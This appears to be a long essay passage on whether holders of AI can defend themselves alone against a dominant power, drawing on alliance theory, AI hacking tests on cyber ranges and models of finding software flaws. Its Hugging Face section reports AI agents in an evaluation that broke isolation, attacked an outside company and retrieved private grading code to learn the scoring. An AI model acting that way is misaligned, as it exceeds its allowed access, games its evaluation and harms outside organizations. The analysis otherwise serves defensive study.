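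Van Evera agrees that states cooperate more closely when they think conquest is easy, and that faith in defense lets an aggressor conquer its victims one at a time. But he thinks other effects outweigh this benefit. States that fear conquest buy more offensive weapons and tolerate reckless allies, and attackers can overrun a victim before help arrives. He suggests that if every power had thought attack was easy in the late 1930s, Hitler would have met firmer opposition, but one of the earlier crises would probably have started the war, with the Allies moving first. A war over the Rhineland in 1936 would have come before Germany had the Skoda works and 11,000 bunkers. Van Evera does not weigh that advantage because he compares only the risk of war.

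Faith in defense does not always invite aggression either. In the late 1880s each of Germany's opponents looked too strong to conquer, and Germany attacked none of them. According to Christensen and Snyder, the trouble in the 1930s was that the defenders believed in defense more than the aggressor did. The same gap could easily open between AI holders and a hegemon, because a holder judges its defenses by the attacks it has seen, while the hegemon can privately test a newer model and discover that those defenses no longer work.

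### Other explanations for the missing coalition

France and Russia were allies in 1914 but not in 1939. Ideological hostility is an obvious explanation, but Christensen and Snyder answer that republican France and autocratic Russia had managed a close alliance. Others have pointed to the new states of Eastern Europe, especially Poland, which separated the Soviet Union from Germany. But Stalin still left the fighting to other countries after he gained a common border with Germany in September 1939. Germany was also stronger relative to France than it had been in 1914, but this alone would not explain a defensive strategy, since a weak state that believes attack has the advantage will try to compensate by striking first.

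The First World War may simply have made everyone dread another, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Christensen and Snyder reply that bloodshed did not trouble Stalin, and that a France concerned only with saving lives would have let Hitler turn east instead of guaranteeing Poland. They also found little evidence that governments had learned to distrust tight alliances as such, but this was not a major focus of their research. Van Evera, who accepts much of their argument, still lists ideological hostility among the reasons the coalition failed, along with British fears that an alliance would make Germany feel encircled and more aggressive.

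Some of the evidence suggests that policy preferences shaped beliefs about the offense-defense balance, rather than the reverse. During the Czech crisis General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on the German fortifications would be a "modernized Somme", but told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. In Britain, the military writer B. H. Liddell Hart decided against sending a large army to the continent before he developed the theory of armored defense that justified the decision. Christensen and Snyder concede that the wish to pass the buck drove some French estimates of the balance, but maintain that French leaders did expect to hold out with British help. With AI, similarly, a company that wants to release a powerful model, or a government that doesn't want to pay for a joint defense, will find it convenient to believe that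 defense has the advantage.

Later critics have focused on 1914. Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that it did not cause the outbreak of the First World War, drawing on newer research into the war's origins and how allies restrain one another. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had tried to explain why European wars spread across the continent, not why they began. Even if Tierney is right about 1914, buck-passing before 1939 still needs an explanation, and that case matters more for an AI holder tempted to stand alone.

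*Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* (Richey, 2020) applies the theory to American allies in a region where China and the United States are rivals. Richey judges that defense has the advantage there and so expects the allies to pass the buck rather than chain-gang in a conflict. This is a forecast from the theory, so it is not evidence for the theory.

### Whether anyone can measure the balance

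AI holders can act on the offense-defense balance only if they can estimate it, and many political scientists doubt that anyone can. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) surveys two decades of the dispute. Critics such as Jack Levy complain that the concept is unclear and hard to measure. Other common objections are that weapons cannot be sorted into offensive and defensive kinds and that states manipulate the balance to suit their strategies. Keir Lieber and Stephen Biddle tested versions of the theory against the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars and concluded that it fails. Biddle argues that results depend on how armies use their forces as well as on technology, as suggested by France and Germany in 1940, which had similar tanks but different tactics.

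Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann answer by narrowing the concept. They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces, and assume that both sides use their forces as well as possible. Analysts can then estimate it with the methods they already use to predict the outcome of a campaign. Critics object that this definition neglects how the two sides' actions interact and confuses the balance with power and skill. Assuming that both sides use their forces well also leaves out much of what went wrong for France in 1940. The assumption would be doubtful for AI holders too, since few households or small firms will use their defenses as well as the technology allows.

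Van Evera prefers a broad definition of the offense-defense balance that includes technology, military doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments and diplomacy. One of his measures is the resource advantage an attacker needs for a given chance of conquest, which is close to the defense multiplier. Using his own estimates for Europe since 1789, he finds that how often wars occur follows the actual balance loosely and leaders' beliefs about it very closely. Richard Betts, Lieber and others object that the definition includes too many variables to measure, and that it makes it true by definition that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Lynn-Jones recommends studying separate balances for the world, for regions and for pairs of states instead of looking for a single one.

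Van Evera also holds that conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he calls a period offense-dominant when attack is merely easier than usual. If he is right, the multiplier was above 1 in nearly all the wars for which European states sought allies. That fits the threshold model, in which a lone holder still loses across a wide range of values where defense is easier.

Van Evera's broad definition also makes it hard to infer from strong defense that no coalition is necessary, because he counts alliances, and the readiness of neutral powers to join the weaker side, among the things that make defense strong. He classes 1871–90 as defense-dominant partly for this reason. In 1875, for example, Britain and Russia together deterred Germany from attacking France again by warning that they would not allow it. France's safety in those years depended partly on support from other powers, so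 a French government would have been wrong to take that safety as proof that it could manage without them.

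## AI attackers against one defended network

Researchers can build a computer network, set an AI to attack it and repeat the trial a dozen times, whereas European governments before the two world wars could only guess how well an attack would go. Such trials help to show whether one organization can keep out a stronger opponent's AI on its own.

### The British test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI planted a vulnerable path in earlier ranges for the models to find, but did not plant one in Zero Energy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s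 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even at that rate, repeated attacks would soon breach the network.

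Progress was fast. AISI had reported only in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company's weakly defended network of about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed that attack but never solved Zero Energy, which its successors solved every time. If a single step between models can make that much difference, a holder whose AI is seven months behind may face attacks that its own model could not have carried out or helped it foresee.

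The price of an attack matters as much as its success rate. At the median cost of $168, attacking a thousand similar networks would cost $168,000, and the attacks could all run at once, so a hegemon would not have to divide its strength. But we cannot get a defense multiplier by comparing the $168 with the five months AISI spent, because the $168 excludes the cost of training the model and much of the five months went into building a test.

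### What the test leaves open

Zero Energy had strong security controls but no active defenders, the people or AI systems that watch for intruders and remove them. A 15-hour run would have given defenders time to notice the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of offensive ability should include them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the result does not show that they would have succeeded with only the planned access.

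This second condition is more realistic than it sounds, since real intruders often start with access they should not have. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as login details that someone had left exposed.

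AISI also switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse to help with attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal who rents the model has to overcome these refusals, but the company that trained it does not. Neither would a government that had taken over the company, so a holder worried about a hegemon needs to prepare for the model without safeguards.

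AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model could find and use a path through a network whose design had passed a security review. The test covered only attack, but an organization with access to GPT-6.2 Astra could run the model against its own network before an attacker does. At $168 a run, weekly runs would cost less than $9,000 a year, although fixing what the model found would cost more.

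AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several real ones, including a previously unknown error that let an attacker impersonate other users. This is encouraging for a holder that wants to defend itself alone, but few holders have AISI's engineers or its access to models. The exercise also took place before any attack, so it does not show how well AI can fight off an intruder who is already inside.

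Results on real systems are less one-sided than those on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, included 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra did not solve show that many individual defenses still hold. But an organization has many systems, and an attacker may need to break only a few.

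OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability as "Critical", and AISI says its results support the rating. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

### Contests in which both sides play

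In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defense together in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. The two teams in each match received identical machines with security flaws. On each team, one AI agent tried to fix the team's machine while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Defenders had full administrative control of their machine, while attackers knew only their target's address. The platform deducted points from a team whose services stopped working.

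Across the 46 team entries, defenders fixed at least one flaw 54.3% of the time and attackers gained a foothold 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But a fix is of limited use if it breaks the service it was meant to protect. Defenders fixed a flaw and kept every service running throughout in only 23.9% of cases, and in only 15.2% did they also have no intruder. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, though with so few matches the tests could have missed a fairly large difference.

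The defenders did much of the damage to themselves. They often changed settings that were already correct, and humans sometimes had to redirect them. What the attackers captured decided only three of the 11 matches with a winner, and the other eight were won by the team that kept its services running better. How much lost service matters depends on the holder, since a government facing conquest might accept a day without email, but a hospital cannot shut down its records whenever it suspects an intruder.

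The strictest measure also makes defense look weaker than it was. Attackers gained no foothold in 33 of the 46 cases (72%), although sometimes they failed to find a flaw that was still there. Putting that 72% into the contest formula, with decisiveness m at 1, gives a defense multiplier of about 2.5. A defender facing an attacker with ten times its resources would then survive about 20% of the time, or about 0.3% with m at 3. These matches are far too short and too few for a real estimate of the multiplier, but the calculation shows that a defensive advantage between equals may do little for a defender with far fewer resources.

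The time limit probably favored the defenders. Balassone and colleagues note that attackers often ran out of time before finishing multi-stage attacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy was about 60 times as long as one of these matches. They used a model from May 2025, so their result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The first two authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software that the paper urges defenders to adopt.

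### Why defenders use AI less freely

Outside a contest, the need to keep systems running has slowed defenders down. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defender's mistake can stop the whole business, as happened in 2024 when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines.

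Defenders may also depend on an AI that refuses to help. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues from the perspective of Cisco's security researchers that restrictions on frontier models hamper teams responding to an attack in progress, while the attackers work without such limits. Bianco wants organizations to have more control over the AI they use for defense. That control would also help them if their AI supplier were the aspiring hegemon.

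An organization's own efforts still help considerably against ordinary attackers. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC judged that established security practices still work, but that AI leaves organizations less room to neglect them.

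The agency sounded more alarmed a week later, after the Zero Energy result. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of frontier models changes how all organizations should calculate risk. This is compatible with the agency's earlier message, because the November attackers used cheap tools against familiar weaknesses, while the models in the AISI test found their own way through a network that followed many of the recommended practices. A firm that does the basics well may be safe from attackers like those in November but unable to stop models like those in the test.

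### Which advantages survive a richer attacker

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, collects nine arguments that defense has the advantage in computer networks and nine that offense does. Lohn then considers how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument.

| For defense | For offense |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the network | Attackers need only one success |
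| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can watch their own systems | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can use powerful computers on site | Attackers choose what to aim for |
| Attackers must get past every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders must keep their systems reliable |
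| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defenders repeat the same weakness in many places |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenders share components whose failure affects many systems |

Several of these arguments change when the attacker is much richer than the defender. The clearest example is the argument that attackers need only one success. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and blocks a million possible techniques, and a weak offensive AI that finds only a thousand. If the defensive AI has missed even one of those thousand, the weaker AI may get in.

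An attacker's wealth makes this worse because it buys more attempts. Suppose a defender has blocked 99.9% of the techniques an attacker might try, and the attacker picks techniques at random. With 1,000 techniques, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. With 10,000, success is almost certain. To bring the chance back down to 63%, the defender would have to block 99.99%, leaving a tenth as many gaps. Failed attempts do warn the defender and reveal the attacker's techniques, and an attack may need several techniques to work in sequence. Both points help the defender, but losing techniques hurts a rich attacker less.

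Lohn points out that if a stronger AI finds everything a weaker one finds and more, an attacker needs an AI at least as good as the defender's. This would protect a holder from attackers with older models, but not from a hegemon, whose AI is better than the holder's.

Being a little more secure than its neighbors usually helps an organization, because a criminal who wants money can choose an easier target. A hegemon that wants to dominate everyone, or one holder in particular, has no reason to go elsewhere. The risk of escalation and the illegitimacy of attack also protect a holder only if someone can punish the attacker, and a hegemon may expect that nobody can.

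A holder also cannot rely on attacks taking time. Lohn notes that states already place hidden access in other countries' critical infrastructure during peacetime so they can use it later. A hegemon could do this to many holders for years before showing any hostility, leaving them no period of open conflict in which to form a coalition.

There may be more defenders than attackers, but a dominant power can run as many attacking agents as it can pay for. Defenders still have a real advantage in that they tell one another about attacks and share the cost of developing protection, but this advantage depends on cooperation.

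Some defensive advantages depend less on the attacker's wealth. An intruder has to run its AI on the victim's computers or exchange data with its own, and either may expose the intrusion. A defender can run the largest model it can afford beside its data. The hegemon's data centers therefore help it less once it is inside the victim's network, but they remain fully useful for work that needs no contact with the victim, such as searching publicly available code for flaws.

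Defenders can also limit in advance how much damage an intrusion could do. Paper ballots, secure backups and manual controls do this no matter how much computing power the attacker has. This may be a weak holder's best chance of standing alone, because it does not require keeping the attacker out. But Lohn warns that AI could erode the advantage if organizations use it to replace people who could have taken over by hand. For example, a passenger cannot take over steering in a self-driving car that has no steering wheel.

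Mathematical proof can limit even a superhuman attacker. If software is provably secure, the attacker has to get around the proof's assumptions, such as the reliability of the hardware. Small organizations might benefit most, since they have fewer systems to protect. Lohn suggests that expert AI could make them harder targets than large companies, which would offset some of the disadvantage of having fewer resources. Lohn still cites the common wisdom that the best attackers will get into any target given enough time, though this assumes that there are always more flaws to find.

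The richest actor may not need the best general AI, since a government could trail companies in AI overall and still use classified data and tools to build a lead in AI for attack. According to the summary of the work published by CSET, Lohn's research center, defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they use their power to impose delays and obstacles, but this is far from guaranteed.

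### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. This is a rare case of a leading laboratory's AIs attacking a smaller organization outside a test environment. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the agents' behavior in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

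Hugging Face faced several hundred agents, which a small security team could hardly match one for one. Astra, the model that later swept Zero Energy, was still upcoming and had no part in the attack, according to OpenAI. A holder that had strengthened its defenses to withstand the July agents would have faced a stronger model within months.

According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. They were not trying to dominate Hugging Face or put it out of business, so its survival is weak evidence that a company could survive an attack meant to do either. A large budget did not guarantee safety. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. Those agents were already working inside OpenAI, so defending against them is a different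 problem from defending against an outside attacker.

METR could examine the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. A victim's own records would not normally contain that reasoning, so outside help with an investigation is most useful when the attacker's side opens its records. The law also offered help, at least in principle, when California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Hugging Face's attacker was a company that investigators could question and a state could sue, whereas a hegemon could refuse to answer to either.

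A breach can also weaken holders other than the victim. In RAND's tests, one AI model built on the progress another had already made against a target, which saved it time and money. The hegemon could likewise attack more cheaply if the victim had only partly repaired a criminal's intrusion. And many holders who run open models on their own machines download them from Hugging Face, so their independence still depends on how well Hugging Face protects its network.

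## Finding and fixing flaws in shared software

Outsiders wrote most of the software on a typical company's network, and the company usually waits for them to fix its flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers and users don't know about, so they have had no time to fix it. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, used four zero-days in Windows. AI now helps both attackers and defenders find such flaws, and more searching by both could leave a weak holder either safer or less safe.

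### Why attack gains first and defense later

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the search for software flaws. A program has a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker and defender search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender puts in D, the attacker can expect to find A × (N − D)/N of these missed flaws, called zero-days.

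When an attacker and a defender search equally hard for flaws in the same software, the expected number of zero-days (flaws the attacker has found and the defender hasn't) first rises and then falls. If there are ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side has found one flaw, 2.5 when each has found five, 0.9 when each has found nine, and none when both have found all ten. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker has few zero-days left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where an attacker can break through gaps in the front until the defender has enough troops to hold all of it.

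This pattern holds only if the defender can eventually block every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship's missile defenses could do so. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through. Software is more favorable to the defender because a program has a finite number of flaws and a correct fix removes a flaw permanently.

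In the software model, the defense multiplier, which is the number of units of attack that each unit of defense offsets, changes as the defender spends more. If a holder considers itself safe when the attacker can expect less than one zero-day, the multiplier is 1.1 once the defender has found one of the ten flaws. It falls to 0.4 at five flaws and returns to 1.1 at nine. Beyond nine, no amount of attacking effort is enough, because fewer than one flaw is left on average. A hegemon's wealth then stops mattering, which is attractive to a holder that wants to stand alone, but reaching this point takes more than nine units of effort. A holder with one unit, facing a hegemon with ten, would find one flaw while the hegemon found all ten.

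A single zero-day may be enough to break in, so a defender also cares about the chance that the attacker finds at least one. Suppose the attacker finds each of the ten flaws with probability a and the defender finds each with probability b. Each flaw becomes a zero-day with probability a(1 − b), and the attacker gets at least one with probability 1 − (1 − a(1 − b))^10. The table shows this probability when both sides are equally good at searching.

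| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds at least one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

Going from 90% to 99% helps the defender more than going from 50% to 90%, even though it means finding fewer extra flaws.

When a defender finds 90% of flaws, a stronger attacker has only a slightly better chance of success than an equal one. An attacker who also finds 90% has a 61% chance, while one who finds 99% has a 65% chance. The flaws the defender misses matter more, and another defender can help find them. If two defenders each find 90% independently and share what they find, together they miss only 1%, and the stronger attacker's chance drops to 9.5% without either defender searching harder.

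### When defenders use similar AIs

Sharing helps this much only if the two defenders find different flaws. If they run the same model in the same way, they may find the same 90%, and the attacker's chance stays at 65%.

Similarity between the attacker's AI and the defender's has the opposite effect. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, and showed that this would help the defender, because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day. But this overlap doesn't help with flaws that only a hegemon's newer model can find. Suppose older models can find only nine of the ten flaws, while the hegemon's can find them all. A hundred holders with older models could pool their findings and still miss the tenth. They would need a partner with a newer model or a different kind of AI.

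Teams using similar AI can find the same flaws, as happened in 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70% of the world's websites. In August, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP during an audit that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Wiz team independently found that flaw and a second one some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* calls the weakness longstanding, yet the two teams found it within weeks of each other.

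The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so finding and fixing flaws removes few that attackers would use. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the most sophisticated later study supports Rescorla's claim about rediscovery but does not settle it. If AIs often rediscover each other's finds, searching for flaws helps defenders more than it used to, but one pair of flaws is not much evidence that they do. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find all the bugs with simple prompts. If human experience still guides the search, people with different experience should find different flaws even when they use the same AI.

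### What record numbers of fixes show

Software makers are fixing more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in its October 2026 update and 1,093 in November's, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). A year earlier it averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft partly credits AI for the increase. When it released the November fixes, it knew of attackers using only one of the flaws they addressed. A researcher had found that flaw using Anthropic's Claude, according to *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026).

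The number of fixes doesn't show what share of the flaws defenders have found. Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws by November. That would be 85% of the total if its products had contained 6,000 at the start of the year, but less than 9% if they had contained 60,000.

Ecologists solve a similar problem by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, the program probably has about 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 flaws, of which the teams have found 70. The estimate would be too low if the teams used similar AIs that tended to find the same flaws. With 35 flaws on both lists, the formula would give about 57, and the teams, having found 55, would wrongly think they were nearly finished.

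Programmers also keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. Goldstein (2026), a former Pentagon official, complains in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that executives pushed AI-written code into their companies without asking whether anyone had checked its security. Goldstein thinks this has added to years of postponed maintenance. AI can thus add flaws as well as speed up the search for them.

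In the PHP case, a few attackers started before the fix was ready. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before PHP released its patches. In the five days after the attacks became public, the security company CrowdSec detected attempts to exploit the flaws from 1,187 internet addresses. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found no mass exploitation, because no publicly available attack worked reliably on a default PHP setup. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported that there were still no mass attacks.

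Some holders protected themselves by disconnecting. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that British and European cyber agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, and that Japanese banks did so. A holder can disconnect without anyone's help, but most can't stay offline for long. CrowdSec also offered a filter that blocked the attack nearly four hours before PHP's fix appeared. Almost everything else that protected website owners, including the discovery of the flaws, came from people they had never met.

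### Organizations that fix flaws late

A fix protects only those who install it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's describe large technology companies, which take attacks seriously and can spend more when the danger grows. Most companies are what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

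Continuing the example, suppose defenders together find 99% of flaws but one firm installs only 90% of the fixes in time. That firm has fixed 89.1% of the flaws, and an attacker who finds 99% of flaws has a 68% chance of getting in. The firm is slightly worse off than a defender who shares nothing, finds 90% of flaws alone and installs every fix.

Publishing a fix may even make late installers less safe, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten the time this takes. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* warns that holders running PHP 8.1 or older will not get an official fix for the flaws at all.

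Murphy and Stone think neglecting security sometimes made sense. Attacks used to need skilled people, who were scarce and had plenty of better targets, so a small firm could reasonably expect attackers to leave it alone. Companies also rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so more small firms become worth attacking. If Murphy and Stone are right, many will invest in security only after attackers have done them serious damage.

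Installing patches faster is also risky, because a fix can break something. Goldstein recalls letting patches "bake in" as a technology chief in Chicago's government and at a hedge fund, which gave others time to discover such problems. This was a mild form of buck-passing, and it worked as long as somebody went first and attackers were slow. Goldstein says that waiting is now too risky for companies. When attackers might exploit a flaw within days, a firm that waits for others to test the fix could suffer a breach before they finish.

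The November 2026 outages show how disruptive mistakes can be, but they are weak evidence that hurried patching was the cause. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded US flights for more than four hours. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government saw no sign of attacks or of a link between the failures. Microsoft partly blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun deploying over the summer, which doesn't suggest a rushed response. The evidence is clearer for the National Security Agency (NSA). The US director of national intelligence attributed its outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. In October, the NSA had told organizations to fix the PHP flaws immediately or go offline.

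Automating the work would help slow organizations most, if they could trust the automation. *One does not simply defend agentically*, the September post by the NCSC's Dave Chismon, warned that defenders' mistakes can do serious damage. It also argued that attackers get a clear signal when an AI's attack works, while defenders often have no comparable way to tell whether a defensive step succeeded. Martin reports that Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. The post advises organizations to start with low-risk uses and to judge others partly by how far a mistake would spread and whether they could undo it. As long as a person has to weigh each action, AI will speed up the discovery of flaws more than the installation of fixes.

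### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

Garfinkel and Dafoe define "the defender" as the whole group of people with an interest in fixing the software. The large advantage that defense gains in their model at high levels of investment is therefore an advantage for the group. It does not support the claim that each holder can do without the others where defense is easier. In this case, defense may become easier because the holders share their work.

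How much cooperation dispersed AI holders need depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer set out three possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In the weakest-link case, islanders each build a stretch of sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. In the best-shot case, several crews fire at one incoming missile, and only the best shot counts. In the third case, everyone's efforts add up, as when neighbors pile sandbags onto the same wall.

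The economist Hal Varian applied these cases to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When total effort counts, his basic model predicts that the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. When the weakest link counts, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort for everyone, because the others would waste any effort above that level.

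Shared software involves best-shot, total-effort and weakest-link problems. Finding and fixing any single flaw is a best-shot problem, because one team with a good fix can protect everyone. Finding most of the flaws in a large program is closer to a total-effort problem, because each team adds to the list. Installing fixes on connected networks is often a weakest-link problem, because an intruder who gets into a careless supplier's network may be able to reach its customers.

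Adding holders makes it more likely that someone finds a given flaw, but also more likely that an intruder gets into at least one holder's systems. Suppose 20 holders act independently. If each has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%. But if each installs fixes well enough to have a 99% chance of keeping intruders out, there is still an 18% chance that at least one is breached. A coalition could therefore leave most of the searching to its strongest members without much harm, but every member would still have to install the fixes on its own systems.

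*Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, shows how weak links can discourage even careful holders. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags may still load a bomb hidden in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 reached the plane in a transferred suitcase.

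Their reasoning also applies to two connected firms. Suppose a breach costs a firm 100, and an unprotected firm has a 10% chance of suffering one directly. Protection costs 9 and stops direct breaches, but an unprotected neighbor still has a 20% chance of passing one on. If the neighbor protects itself, the firm should too, since 9 is less than the expected loss of 10. If the neighbor doesn't, the firm's total expected cost is 29 with protection and 28 without it, because the chance of a breach through the neighbor reduces the value of protection from 10 to 8. The situation is therefore stable if both firms protect themselves or if neither does. With ten unprotected neighbors, protection would be worth only about 1 to the firm.

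This resembles the Stag Hunt, in which each hunter will cooperate if confident that the others will. Kunreuther and Heal consider insurance, liability, subsidies, inspections and regulation as ways to move everyone to the better outcome. All of these need an institution that can reward or punish holders, but none requires holders to fight for one another, so holders may need some common rules even when they don't need an alliance.

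### Restricted access to the best defensive AI

Anthropic organized sharing on a large scale in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a general release. The defenders included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and dozens of other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models.

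The flaw-finding formula shows why a head start could matter. Suppose older AI finds 50% of flaws and a new model finds 99%. If everyone gets the new model on the same day, attackers can soon find 99% of flaws while defenders have fixed only the 50% they already knew about. The attackers' chance of finding at least one zero-day is then 99.9%. If defenders have time to find and fix 99% before attackers get the model, that chance falls to 9.5%. Most of the benefit comes from having time to install fixes, so a head start helps less for organizations that take months to install them.

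A selective program also does less for holders outside it. They get fixes for the common software that the chosen defenders examine, but Murphy and Stone note that many organizations also run their own software and systems. Nobody else will search that code for flaws. OpenAI has tried to reach more defenders. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative gave open-source projects access to otherwise restricted cybersecurity models. According to Constantin, OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidized access for defenders with few resources.

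OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two-month effort to fix PHP as the work of an OpenAI-led coalition of software maintainers, researchers and security providers. It proposes a five-stage process for future flaws (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The first group confirms the flaw and tests a fix. Organizations that need time to prepare learn about it next, then governments, then a wider circle of distributors and operators. After the release, the group helps everyone else install the fix. The software's maintainers have the final say over who learns early, and some participants may receive a working attack if their job requires it.

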